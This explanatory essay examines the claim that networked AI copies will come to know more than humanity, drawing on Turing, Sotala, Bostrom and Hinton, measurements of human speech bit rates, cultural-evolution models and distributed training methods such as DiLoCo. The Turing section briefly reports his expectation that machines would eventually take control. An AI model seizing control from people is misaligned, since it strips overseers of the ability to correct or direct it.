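# Will networked machines come to know more than humanity does? The argument from machine knowledge sharing

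## What is the argument, and what would it mean to exceed human collective knowledge?

The argument from machine knowledge sharing starts from a difference between people and computers. A person can pass on what she has learned only by talking, writing or showing, and whatever she has not passed on is lost when she dies. A computer can quickly send another computer an exact copy of what it has learned. Some writers conclude that a network of machines will in time know more than humanity has accumulated. The idea goes back at least to 1951. Its best-known advocate today is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks.

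A neural network is a program made up largely of adjustable numbers, called weights, which store what it has learned. During training, a procedure measures how well the network did on a batch of data and calculates a list of small changes to the weights, called the gradient. Because weights are numbers, an engineer can load the same set onto a thousand computers and run a thousand copies, or instances with identical weights. Each copy can also work on a different job as an agent, which is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

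Collective knowledge is what a group knows as a whole, in its members' heads, its records and its established practices. A hospital's collective knowledge includes its surgeons' skill, its patient files and the habit of counting swabs before closing a wound.

### From Turing to Hinton

The mathematician Alan Turing stated most of the argument in two sentences at the end of a radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He spent most of the talk on how a schoolmaster might educate a machine, then asked what would follow if such machines existed. He wrote that they would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He expected them to outstrip people before long and at some stage to take control. Turing's machines teach each other by talking, as people do. His scheme includes a mechanic who can return a machine to an earlier state, as engineers now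 do with saved weights, but he did not propose loading one machine's state into another.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that people can share the patterns of connections in their brains only slowly, through language, whereas a machine can pass its learned patterns directly to another machine.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, identified four "co-operative advantages". Raising a person to do productive work takes two or three decades, while copying a digital mind is quick and costs only the hardware to run it. Copies that share one set of goals would have no reason to free-ride on each other, as members of large human groups do. People misunderstand each other because they attach different concepts to the same word; copies would have nearly the same concepts, and could also send far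 more information at once. A mind that had mastered a skill might package it as a module and give it to all the others. In the extreme case, which Sotala takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a population would keep its skills in a handful of shared modules and individuals would learn very little.

Sotala attached conditions to this. Skills can be transferred only to the extent that they are modular, and most of the advantages depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. He thought improving intelligence could be slow if it turns out to be a collection of specialized tricks with no compact theory behind it. Present-day neural networks meet his conditions only partly. People can copy a whole network's weights without understanding them, but moving a single skill into a different network is harder.

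Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a scenario in which a billion copies of one program synchronise their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. The historian Yuval Noah Harari introduced the idea to a general audience in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), using the terms "connectivity" and "updateability". When a laboratory finds a new medicine, it is nearly impossible to update every human doctor in the world, but a network could update all its machine doctors at once.

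Hinton's version is the most exact about the mechanism, because he helped invent the machinery. The abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* begins with hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but the same model can run on physically different machines, which makes the model "immortal". Cheaper, low-power computers could instead exploit the quirks of their own circuits, as brains do. Their knowledge would then be lost when the hardware failed, unless a newer machine learned to mimic the older one's outputs, a process he calls slow and painful. Thousands of digital copies, by contrast, can each train on different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy gets what all of them learned.

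Hinton gave the public a simpler picture in a 2023 BBC interview, which Slovenske novice's *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja* relays. He compared the machines to 10,000 people who would all automatically know whatever any one of them had learned. He has not changed his position since. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), which summarizes his January 2026 lecture at Queen's University, reports him arguing that digital computation is inherently superior to biological computation.

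*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, gives a shorter version of the argument, in a single clause. It says that AI systems, compared with humans, can "absorb more knowledge, and communicate at higher bandwidth". Bandwidth is the number of bits a channel carries each second. Harari is among the paper's 25 authors. The paper is about risk and regulation, and it gives no figure or reference for the comparison, so the sentence is evidence that a group of prominent researchers found the claim obvious, but it adds no further support for it.

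### The premises

None of these authors sets the reasoning out as a proof. Put into steps, it runs like this:

1. People transfer what they know slowly, and at death they lose whatever they have not transferred.
2. Machines copy what they have learned exactly, and keep it.
3. So the stock of knowledge in a network of machines grows by everything that any of its members learns.
4. A stock that grows this way overtakes a stock that grows more slowly.

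Therefore a network of machines will in time know more than humanity does.

The argument infers from the mortality of individuals that humanity as a whole is at a disadvantage, which does not follow without a further premise. When a chemist dies, any knowledge she never recorded or taught is lost, but her papers and the methods her students learned remain part of collective knowledge. One therefore has to show that the losses are large compared with what records and students preserve.

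A network's stock of knowledge grows only by the different things its members learn, so the claim that it grows by everything they learn is also a little loose. If two copies each learn 100 facts and 60 of those are the same, the network gains 140 facts, and if ten thousand copies read the same encyclopaedia, it gains one encyclopaedia. Hinton allows for this when he gives his thousands of copies thousands of different datasets. The argument therefore needs a supply of new and varied things to learn, which copying does not provide.

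If humanity and the network both gain knowledge at constant rates, simple arithmetic shows whether the network will overtake humanity. Suppose humanity holds H units of knowledge and adds h a year, while the network holds M and adds m. If m is larger than h, the network catches up after (H − M) / (m − h) years. With made-up numbers, a network that starts at 100 units and adds 40 a year catches up with a humanity that starts at 1,000 and adds 10 a year after 900 / 30 = 30 years. But if the network's gain each year is only nine tenths of the previous year's, its total future gains come to 40 / (1 − 0.9) = 400 units. It then levels off at 500 and never gets near humanity, despite learning four times as fast at the start. Gains would shrink like this if the network learned mainly from what people already know and had worked through most of it.

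When people read what machines publish, it becomes part of human collective knowledge too. A network that explained all its findings in words people could follow might add to human knowledge nearly as fast as to its own. For machines to get ahead and stay ahead, people must be unable to absorb some of what the machines know, because there is too much of it, it arrives too fast or it is too hard to understand.

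### Pooled knowledge and common knowledge

"What a group knows" can mean several things, and logicians have exact definitions for the main ones. Pooled knowledge, which logicians call distributed knowledge, is whatever follows from everything the members know put together, even if no single member knows it. The knowledge that every member has is much smaller. Common knowledge is smaller still, because everyone must know it, know that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

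Suppose a nurse, A, knows that a patient is on a blood thinner (p). A pharmacist, B, doesn't know what the patient has been prescribed, but knows that if he is on a blood thinner, the new painkiller is unsafe for him (p implies q). At first neither of them knows that the painkiller is unsafe for him (q), but both know it once they talk.

In the formal treatment, a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation she cannot rule out. Here there are four situations, since p and q can each be true or false. The nurse can rule out the two in which p is false, which leaves "p and q" and "p and not q". The pharmacist can rule out only "p and not q". Their pooled knowledge is whatever is true in every situation that neither of them can rule out. The only such situation is "p and q", so q was pooled knowledge before either of them spoke.

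After two parties discuss q face to face, q is common knowledge between them. If they instead communicate by messages that may get lost, q never becomes common knowledge, because each confirmation would need its own confirmation. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in the 1980s that no number of successful messages is enough under those conditions, so sending messages faster does not help.

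The conversation let both of them know q, which was already in the pool. The same is true of statements about the world in general, though not of statements about who knows what. Communication brings members up to the level of the pool, and the pool grows only when somebody learns something that is new to it. In a network with perfect and instant sharing, every member would know nearly everything in the pool, which is far more than human groups ever manage. The size of the pool would still depend on what the members had observed. Sharing can help it grow indirectly, since a nurse who knows q may make an observation that she would not otherwise have thought of.

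The other consequence of this definition is that pooled knowledge includes everything that follows logically from what the members know, however long it would take to work out. Turing mentioned in his talk that mathematicians had worked for hundreds of years on Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved only in the 1990s. By this definition, the theorem was part of the mathematicians' pooled knowledge as soon as they had the axioms it follows from. So humanity's pooled knowledge is much larger than what people have actually worked out. Some of the rest is out of reach because the pieces lie with people who have never met, and some because nobody has done the reasoning. A machine that combined the pieces or did the reasoning could come to know things that no person knows, without making any new observations.

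### What "exceed" could mean

A network can exceed any one person more easily than it can exceed humanity, and Hinton makes the easier comparison when he says that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. His example of 10,000 people who share everything is also meant to show how a chatbot could outdo an individual. But human organisations also outdo individuals. Sotala reports an objection by the AI researcher Bach that corporations, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than their members, and that AI would only bring more of the same. Sotala replies that organisations get less efficient as they grow and cannot copy a skill from one employee to the next. This is a fair point about efficiency, but it doesn't show that a network that exceeds any individual would also exceed humanity.

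A harder target is to exceed the written record, meaning all books, papers, files and databases. A model that has learned from text starts with knowledge that is already in the record. To go beyond it, the model has to draw conclusions that nobody has written down, or learn from something other than text, such as instruments, experiments or the jobs its copies do. Fast sharing helps with learning from jobs. A thousand agents at a thousand workplaces will encounter many things that nobody has recorded, and if each could pass what it learned to the rest, the network would hold all of it.

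Collective knowledge in the full sense is everything that people know, including what they have never written down, and the argument's conclusion seems to be about knowledge in this sense. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, such as a midwife's skill with her hands or a potter's sense of when the clay has dried enough. Other knowledge is easy to put into words but nobody has bothered, such as which valve on the old pump sticks in winter. Billions of people have knowledge of both kinds, and no one has an inventory of it. However quickly machines share with each other, they first have to get this knowledge from people or rediscover it themselves.

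The answer also depends on whether "more" means a larger amount of knowledge or everything people know plus something they don't. A network could hold a larger amount and still lack things that every farmer knows. Comparing amounts also requires a unit, and bits won't work, because a thermometer that logs the temperature every second produces many bits but very little that anyone would call knowledge.

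Last, a network might produce new knowledge faster than people do. It could do this while still knowing far less than humanity in total. When Hinton lectured in Toronto in 2023, an audience member asked whether AI could come up with the law of gravity if nobody had devised it yet (University of Toronto, 2023). That question is about producing knowledge, which a system that had merely absorbed every physics book might be unable to do.

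Hinton has recently made a claim that fits none of these. ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports that at a debate in Tenerife in October 2026, he said AI will come to understand things that people never will, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. This claim is about what a mind can grasp at all, and the argument from sharing gives it little support. Ten thousand rats that shared everything they learned would still not understand prime numbers, so if machines do go beyond human understanding, it will have to be because of how well they think.

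### In what sense a machine knows

This argument assumes that machines know things, which some people deny. Storing information is clearly not enough, since an encyclopaedia stores history without knowing it. Turing described a machine that would eventually make every possible statement. It would state every truth, but he called its verdicts quite worthless because it would also state about as many falsehoods.

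A more useful standard is based on performance. A system knows something if it reliably gives the right answer, however the question is worded, and can use that answer in further work. This is the sense that tests can measure, and the one Hinton and the others use when they speak of machines learning and knowing.

One objection is that this leaves out half of what people mean by "knowledge". The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which is getting things right through a reliable ability, from reflective knowledge, which also requires understanding why one's belief deserves trust. A critic can grant machines animal knowledge but deny them reflective knowledge, on the grounds that they cannot justify their outputs and give true and invented answers with the same fluency. Hinton, quoted in *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026), concedes that chatbots "know everything" but "occasionally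 just make stuff up".

He does not accept what critics infer from it. At the Tenerife debate, ABC Color reports, he pointed out that people also reconstruct their memories and confabulate about things they think they know, and that models which learn from human activity will naturally do the same. His reply is reasonable, but it shows only that confabulation is compatible with knowledge, as when a witness misremembers the colour of a car but still knows other things about what happened. Each system has to be tested to see whether it can tell its sound beliefs from its inventions and give reasons for the sound ones.

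On the same panel, the psychologist Steven Pinker agreed that people had underestimated language models, but said their usefulness would depend on giving correct answers and having those answers checked. In his view, science, responsible journalism and democracy are strong because they have ways to question and correct claims, though none of them is infallible. Hinton said that when a far superior AI one day tells people something is true, they had better believe it.

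Pinker's point suits the comparison with humanity better than the usual form of the objection. Hardly anyone can personally justify the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Most people take it from astronomers, and the group holds the justification. By that standard, it is fair to ask whether the network can catch its own mistakes, but not to demand that each machine justify everything it says. The nurse and the pharmacist show why that matters. Suppose the pharmacist is wrong and the painkiller is safe for patients on blood thinners. After they talk, both believe that it is unsafe for this patient, a false belief that neither held before. With ten thousand agents, the same exchange would leave all of them mistaken, and their agreement would be no evidence that they were right.

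## How slowly do people share knowledge, and how have they built up so much of it?

The argument's first premise is that people pass on what they know slowly. Researchers have measured the rate in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so it takes ten bits to pick one item out of 1,024. *Brain Computer Symbiosis* reviews earlier studies and gives a range of about 1 to 50 bits a second for human communication, from Morse code to reading. A typical American home downloads data at about 262 million bits a second, according to Zimmer (2024).

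### Thirty-nine bits or ten

The best-known figure for speech comes from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading aloud the same 15 short texts in translation, cut out any pause longer than 150 milliseconds, and counted syllables per second. Then they turned to large collections of written text to work out how much each syllable adds for a listener who has just heard the one before it. If x is the previous syllable and y is the next one, the average information per syllable is

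−Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / p(x)]

where p(x, y) is how often the pair occurs, p(x) is how often x occurs, and the sum runs over all pairs. A syllable that nearly always follows x adds almost nothing, and a surprising one adds a lot. The results ran from 4.8 bits a syllable in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. Eight bits amount to a choice among 256 equally likely syllables, as CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains.

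Multiplying the two measurements gives bits per second. People speak languages with dense syllables more slowly, so the rates are similar across languages, averaging 39 bits per second with a standard deviation of 5. Trott points out in *Do different languages really convey information at the same rate?* that the sample has no languages from the families that include Swahili and Arabic. It also includes only native speakers. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* reports that people speaking a second language transmit much less information per second, because they speak more slowly and pronounce words in full where a native speaker would shorten them.

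The larger problem is that the calculation accounts only for the previous syllable in the same word, while listeners use the whole conversation. Someone who hears "she stirred some milk into her cof-" hardly needs the last syllable. So 39 bits a second is too high as a measure of what is new to the listener.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, allow for this. They use an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English text carries only about one bit per character, since a reader can guess most of the letters. At a comfortable narration pace of 160 words a minute, with five characters a word, speech carries 160 / 60 × 5 × 1, or about 13 bits a second. Bergey and DeDeo, whose estimate *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites, also got about 13 when they measured words instead of syllables.

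Zheng and Meister surveyed nearly a century of measurements, including some of speech, and concluded that people do almost everything at roughly 10 bits a second.

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising a string of binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards (world record) | 17.7 |
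| Reading English | 28–45 |

Each estimate comes from counting the different outcomes the person could have produced, expressing that count in bits, and dividing by the time taken. A deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion who memorised one in 12.74 seconds took in about 226 bits, or 17.7 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings in the next second, which is about ten bits.

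The measure counts only differences that matter to the task, so hitting a key slightly harder adds nothing, because the text comes out the same. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes the 10 bits as the rate at which people make high-level choices, such as which face of the cube to turn next. It leaves out gripping the cube, coordinating the muscles and correcting by touch, which are far more complex. In an exchange reported in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object on these grounds that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which in their view makes up most of a person's information throughput. The figure of 10 bits a second describes how fast people take in and act on things they can attend to, but it is a poor guide to how fast they pick up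 a craft, because a good part of what a surgeon or a potter knows is in those unconscious movements.

### A hundred bits a sentence

Hinton estimates that language conveys only roughly 100 bits a sentence, according to Jason vs the Noise (2026). A 20-word sentence has about 100 characters, which is 100 bits at Shannon's rate of one bit per character. Reading it aloud at 160 words a minute takes 7.5 seconds, which comes to about 290 bits at Coupé's rate of 39 bits a second. The true figure for a long sentence is therefore in the low hundreds at most, so Hinton's number is fine as an order of magnitude.

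The bit rate of speech is less useful as a measure of how much knowledge people share. The bits measure how hard the signal is to predict, and Trott stresses that uncertainty about signals is different from uncertainty about meanings. By this standard, someone reading random syllables aloud transmits more than someone giving a lecture.

When the nurse tells the pharmacist "He's on a blood thinner", the message has 23 characters, so about 23 bits, and as the answer to a yes-or-no question it could be a single bit. The pharmacist can work out from it which other drugs to avoid besides the painkiller, and what to watch for after surgery, because she spent years learning pharmacology. Jiang explains more generally that speakers share a language, a history and a situation, so a few words can point to a large body of knowledge that the listener already has.

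Words that tell an expert a lot can tell a five-year-old almost nothing. Two specialists can settle in a minute something that would take a beginner a year to follow, so the slowness of language limits people most when one has a lot to learn from another. Machines exchange far more bits than people do, but the number of bits is a poor measure of learning for both.

### The yearly total

Someone who listens to speech for eight hours every day hears about 10.5 million seconds of it in a year. At 39 bits a second, that comes to 410 million bits, or 51 megabytes. Streaming high-definition video takes about 5 million bits a second by Zimmer's figure, so 82 seconds of video carries as many bits as the year of speech. At Zheng and Meister's 13 bits a second, the year of speech would come to 17 megabytes. As an upper limit for a lifetime, they calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits a second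 day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

If eight billion people all listened at 39 bits a second, they would together take in 312 billion bits every second, about as much as 62,000 film streams. Each person takes in information very slowly, but humanity's advantage is that there are so many people, in different places and doing different things.

The total is an upper limit and a poor measure of knowledge. It counts the same weather forecast a million times if a million people hear it. It also includes gossip, adverts, things the listeners already knew, and lectures that nobody remembers a week later. Not everyone can listen at once, either, because someone has to talk. Humanity as a whole gains only the part that is new to everyone, and nobody has measured that part.

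### Getting around the channel

People could not have built up so much knowledge if they had to pass it all on in 100-bit sentences, but they often teach without using sentences at all. An apprentice watches a potter's hands and copies what she sees, including steps that neither of them can explain. Henrich (2015), an anthropologist, gives another example in *The Secret of Our Success*. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash bitter cassava, then leave part of it to stand for two days before baking it. This removes cyanide that would otherwise poison people over years. A cook could skip a step to save work and notice no harm, so the technique survives because learners copy it faithfully. The community knows how to make cassava safe, in the sense that its established practice does so, even if no cook knows why.

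Teaching makes better use of the channel because the teacher chooses what goes through it. *Experimental Evidence for the Co-Evolution of Hominin Tool-Making Teaching and Language* (Morgan et al., 2015) describes an experiment in which people learned to strike stone flakes and passed the skill along a chain of learners. Some could only examine finished flakes, some could watch, and others had a teacher, with or without speech. Watching did not clearly improve on examining the flakes, but teaching did, and teaching with speech worked best. A teacher who says "hit nearer the edge" at the right moment can save the learner an hour of bad strikes.

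Writing lets people learn from someone who died before they were born. It also lets a group keep far more knowledge than its members can remember, since readers can look something up when they need it and forget it afterwards. Print made copies cheap, so one fire or careless copyist could no longer destroy or corrupt the only copy of a text, and readers in different cities could find mistakes in the same edition.

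Most importantly, learning a result takes much less time than finding it. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, and his proof runs to well over a hundred pages. A number theorist can study it in months without going through his dead ends, and anybody else can learn in one sentence that the theorem is true.

People also divide the work. A pilot can rely on the alloy a metallurgist developed for the plane without knowing what is in it. Specialisation lets eight billion people, each with a small memory, know mostly different things, but each person has to depend on others and know whom to ask.

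### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the Collective Brain*, argue that societies produce ideas much as networks of neurons produce thoughts. They give less credit to lone geniuses than most people do, and more to lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing things. On their account, the rate of innovation therefore depends on how many people are in contact, how faithfully they copy each other, and how much they vary. These factors can conflict, since perfect copying would leave no variation to choose from. The blogger alexiglad, in *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, considers slow transfer an advantage because people who learn gradually and separately come to see things differently. This is plausible, but the post doesn't test it directly.

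If knowledge depends on the size of the group, a group that shrinks should lose some. Henrich (2004) built a small model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the present one. Learners fall short on average, by an amount α that is larger for harder skills. But their results vary, by an amount β, and now and then one of them surpasses the teacher. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

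Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a constant from the statistics of extreme values. More learners means a better best learner, who then sets the standard for the next generation. Skill holds steady when N equals e raised to the power (α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β, that takes about 1,700 people, and if α is nine times β, about 4,600. (The ratios are made up.) The logarithm also means that extra people help less and less. Each doubling of the population adds the same 0.69β, whether it adds 1,000 people or a billion.

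Henrich's example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there. Over the millennia the Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools and catching fish, and their toolkit was one of the simplest that ethnographers have described. With the ratios above, 4,000 people would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

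In *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity*, Derex and colleagues (2013) tested the idea in the laboratory. They put players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to make two things in a computer game, a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net. The players then made their own over many rounds and could learn from what others in their group had made. Larger groups lost less of the original designs, improved on them more often, and were more likely to keep both, while small groups tended to lose the net.

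*Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argues that models like Henrich's link population to skill only under implausible conditions. Learners must be able to pick out the best practitioner and copy that person. If children mostly learn from their parents, or people copy whatever the majority does, the link disappears. The paper also argues that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the models' predictions. For example, hunter-gatherers' toolkits don't reliably get more complex as populations grow. But *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared fishing gear in ten island societies, a small sample, and found more kinds of tools where there were more people.

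The critics have the better case about prehistory, since Tasmania is a single example and the islanders may have had less use for the tools they gave up. The experiment does show, more narrowly, that a larger group can keep a difficult skill more reliably when its members can see who is doing well. Exam results, product reviews and scientific journals make that much easier to see now than it was in the Pleistocene.

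### The burden of knowledge

As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. The economist Jones (2009) describes this problem in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. An inventor can spend longer learning, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or she can learn a narrower field, in which case she needs colleagues who know the rest.

Jones looked for both responses in US patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The number of inventors on a patent grew by about 17 per cent per decade, and the chance that an inventor would switch fields between patents fell by about 6 per cent per decade. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that Nobel laureates and other noted inventors made their major contributions about six years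 later at the end of the century than at its start. If a working life runs from 25 to 65, losing the first six years shortens it by 15 per cent.

Those decades also brought cheap phone calls and email, which made it easier to work in teams, and employers began to ask for more degrees. Jones partly answers these alternative explanations by pointing out that teams are larger and inventors more specialised in fields where patents build on more earlier work. Cheap email alone would not produce that pattern. Age at first invention, however, hardly differs between fields. His model accounts for this by letting people in deeper fields specialise more instead of studying longer, but this also makes age differences between fields weak evidence for the theory.

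### Would a faster channel help?

Some of the limits in this section come from the medium people use to share knowledge, and people have already removed many of them. Speech reaches only those within earshot and is gone once spoken. Writing, print and the internet overcame distance, delay and the cost of copies, at least for knowledge that people can put into words. Anyone allowed to read a paper on the web can get it within seconds.

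A text can take an afternoon to read, and the evidence suggests that most of this delay comes from the reader. Print doesn't limit speed, yet people read only two or three times faster than they listen, and they understand less when they skim at 700 words a minute. Languages also seem to have evolved to suit people's limited capacity to process information in sequence. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, found that real languages limit how much the earlier part of an utterance reveals about the rest, and so how much a listener has to remember to predict what comes next. Simulated codes that did the same divided messages into units resembling words and phrases.

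Elon Musk founded Neuralink to get around this limit with electrodes in the brain. Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate through them at about 10 bits a second, a rate he could match by telephone. The senses gather about a billion bits a second, and Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the two rates would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel. They seem able to have only one at a time, and nobody knows why. The prediction about Musk could be wrong because, as Jiang notes, all the existing measurements relied on ordinary bodies and ordinary tasks, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside. But even with a perfect implant, people would have to understand what it delivered one thing at a time.

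Limited lifespans also slow the accumulation of knowledge. Even when an expert's papers and students preserve what she knew, her successor is born knowing none of it and needs 25 years or more to reach the point where she started. If Jones is right, this period gets longer with each generation. Faster communication would shorten it only a little, because people spend most of it learning things that are already written down.

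## How do copies of one model pool what they learn?

A copy of a model has everything the original had learned as soon as its weights load, whereas a human expert's successor may need 25 years to learn what the expert knew. But copying alone adds no new knowledge to the network, so the copies also have to learn different things and combine them. Engineers have a reliable way to do this during training.

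### Averaging gradients

Training a large model is too much work for one computer, so engineers load the same weights onto many computers and give each one a different part of the data. Each copy reads a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted the words, and calculates a gradient. The copies then average their gradients, and every copy makes the same changes to its weights. With M copies, the step is

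new weights = old weights + η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

where g₁ is the list of changes that the first copy's batch calls for, and so on, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. (Textbooks usually define the gradient with the opposite sign and subtract it.)

Suppose three copies compute changes of +0.4, +0.1 and −0.2 to one weight, each from its own batch. The average is +0.1, so all three raise that weight by 0.1 times the learning rate η, including the copy that computed a decrease. The copies remain identical, and each moves on to its next batch.

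If the batches are the same size, the result matches, apart from rounding, what one very fast computer would get from reading all the data itself. The copies work like clerks who each add up part of a long column of figures, rather than like colleagues who tell each other what they have found. Any difference in what the copies have learned lasts no longer than a single step, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second.

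Exchanging updates this often takes a lot of bandwidth. For a model with a trillion weights, an update at 16 bits per weight is 16 trillion bits. A 400-gigabit link, of the kind used in AI data centres, carries it in 40 seconds, while a one-gigabit office connection takes about 4.4 hours. Data centres take much less than 40 seconds by splitting the update across thousands of links. But Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that even in data centres, moving data will start to hold back training runs of more than about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations.

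### Synchronising less often

Copies can also train separately for a while, then combine their weights. Google researchers introduced this approach, called federated averaging, in 2016, so that phones could improve a shared model without uploading what people typed on them. Each phone trains on its own data and sends back its changed weights. A server then averages the weights, and phones with more data count for more.

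DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, does something similar for language models. As *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes it, M copies train in parallel, ideally each on its own group of closely connected chips, and synchronise only every H steps. If θ is the set of weights they all start from and θ₁ is what the first copy has after H steps, the average change is

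Δ = [(θ₁ − θ) + (θ₂ − θ) + … + (θ_M − θ)] / M

Adding Δ to θ would give the plain average of the copies' weights. DiLoCo also adds momentum by repeating part of the changes from earlier rounds, so movement in a steady direction builds up. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), this works much better than plain averaging.

There are many variants, and *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) lists some that reduce peak bandwidth, waiting, the size of updates or the damage from failures. Google's 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, so each is synchronised once every 24 steps. A central program combines the fragments from whichever copies have reported, without waiting for slow or broken ones. In simulations with eight data centres, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the method needs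 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, against 198 for ordinary training. In real training runs, its models scored an average of 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, against 64.4 for ordinary training. The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

People outside the big companies have trained a shared model over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports on a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers and other outside participants trained together, joining and leaving as they liked. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes the method and reports that at most 20 participants took part at a time, synchronising every 30 steps. The model did about as well as centrally trained ones of similar size, though one of those was Llama 2, from 2023. The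 biggest developers have less reason to train this way. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI considers it technically possible to spread a ten-gigawatt training run over a dozen distant sites, but expects developers to build much larger single sites first.

Infrequent synchronisation works less well as the number of copies grows. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) trained models with 178 million weights, using between 1 and 128 copies that synchronised every 30 steps. Every method that reduced communication did worse relative to ordinary training as copies were added. With 128 copies, DiLoCo's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 16.5 per cent higher than with ordinary training. The paper's own method, IsoLoCo, reduced DiLoCo's loss by 5.8 per cent but still did worse than ordinary training. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies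 when the copies synchronise. In a run with eight copies, this cut the number of synchronisations from 65 to 49 and improved on DiLoCo's test scores, although the model still scored 4.25 points lower than with ordinary training at following instructions.

These losses may arise partly because averaging shrinks the changes that the copies make. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found that the changes made by different copies are almost at right angles to each other. If each of M copies makes a change of length R, the average change has length of about R/√M, so with 16 copies it is a quarter as long. Measured along any one copy's direction, the average change is about R/M, or a sixteenth of the change that copy made. The paper's remedy is to average the lengths and the directions separately. With 16 copies, doing this for everything except the layer that represents words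 raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text and from 28.2 to 33.6 on images.

Changes at right angles could mean that the copies had learned different things, or that much of each change was noise specific to its batch. In either case, a lesson that only one copy had encountered would reach the others in a much weaker form. This hardly matters in ordinary training, where anything important appears in many batches. It matters more for Hinton's picture of 10,000 people who share everything, because with plain averaging each person's discovery would reach the others at about a ten-thousandth of its strength. Engineers can get around this by training on the important lesson many times, but someone has to identify that lesson first.

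### How much of the traffic is knowledge?

The number of bits that copies exchange is a poor measure of how much knowledge they share. People who make the argument often compare the 100 bits in a sentence with the trillions of bits that machines can exchange, and those counts are right. But when a copy learns that the valve on the old pump sticks in winter, training changes a huge number of its weights by tiny amounts, and the others receive the whole list of changes, which would be just as long if the copy had learned nothing.

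By Douillard's figures, synchronising less often cut bandwidth by a factor of 236 with nearly the same scores, which suggests that most of the traffic is unnecessary. Compression results suggest the same. When *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reduced each number in the updates from 16 bits to 4, the loss rose by 0.09 per cent and the average text score fell from 55.4 to 55.3. Image scores fell more, from 36.6 to 34.4. But at 2 bits, the loss rose by 32 per cent.

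An uncompressed update takes up far more bits than the text it came from, but it can't contain more about the world than the text did, because the copy calculated it from that text and from weights that all the copies already had. The 72-billion-weight model processed about 8 million tokens at each step, a token being a word or part of one. At four characters per token and Shannon's one bit per character, that is about 32 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, an uncompressed update is about 1.15 trillion bits, or 36,000 times as many.

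So it would take far less bandwidth for the copies to send each other the text instead of updates. But then every copy would have to process all of it, which would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. A copy that receives an update can skip the reading because another copy has already done it, while people still have to read what others have written. This is a real advantage over people, but the bit counts don't measure it.

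### Merging weights that were trained apart

Engineers sometimes want to combine models that have trained separately for weeks on different tasks. The simplest way is to average their weights, but whether this works depends a great deal on the weights the models started from.

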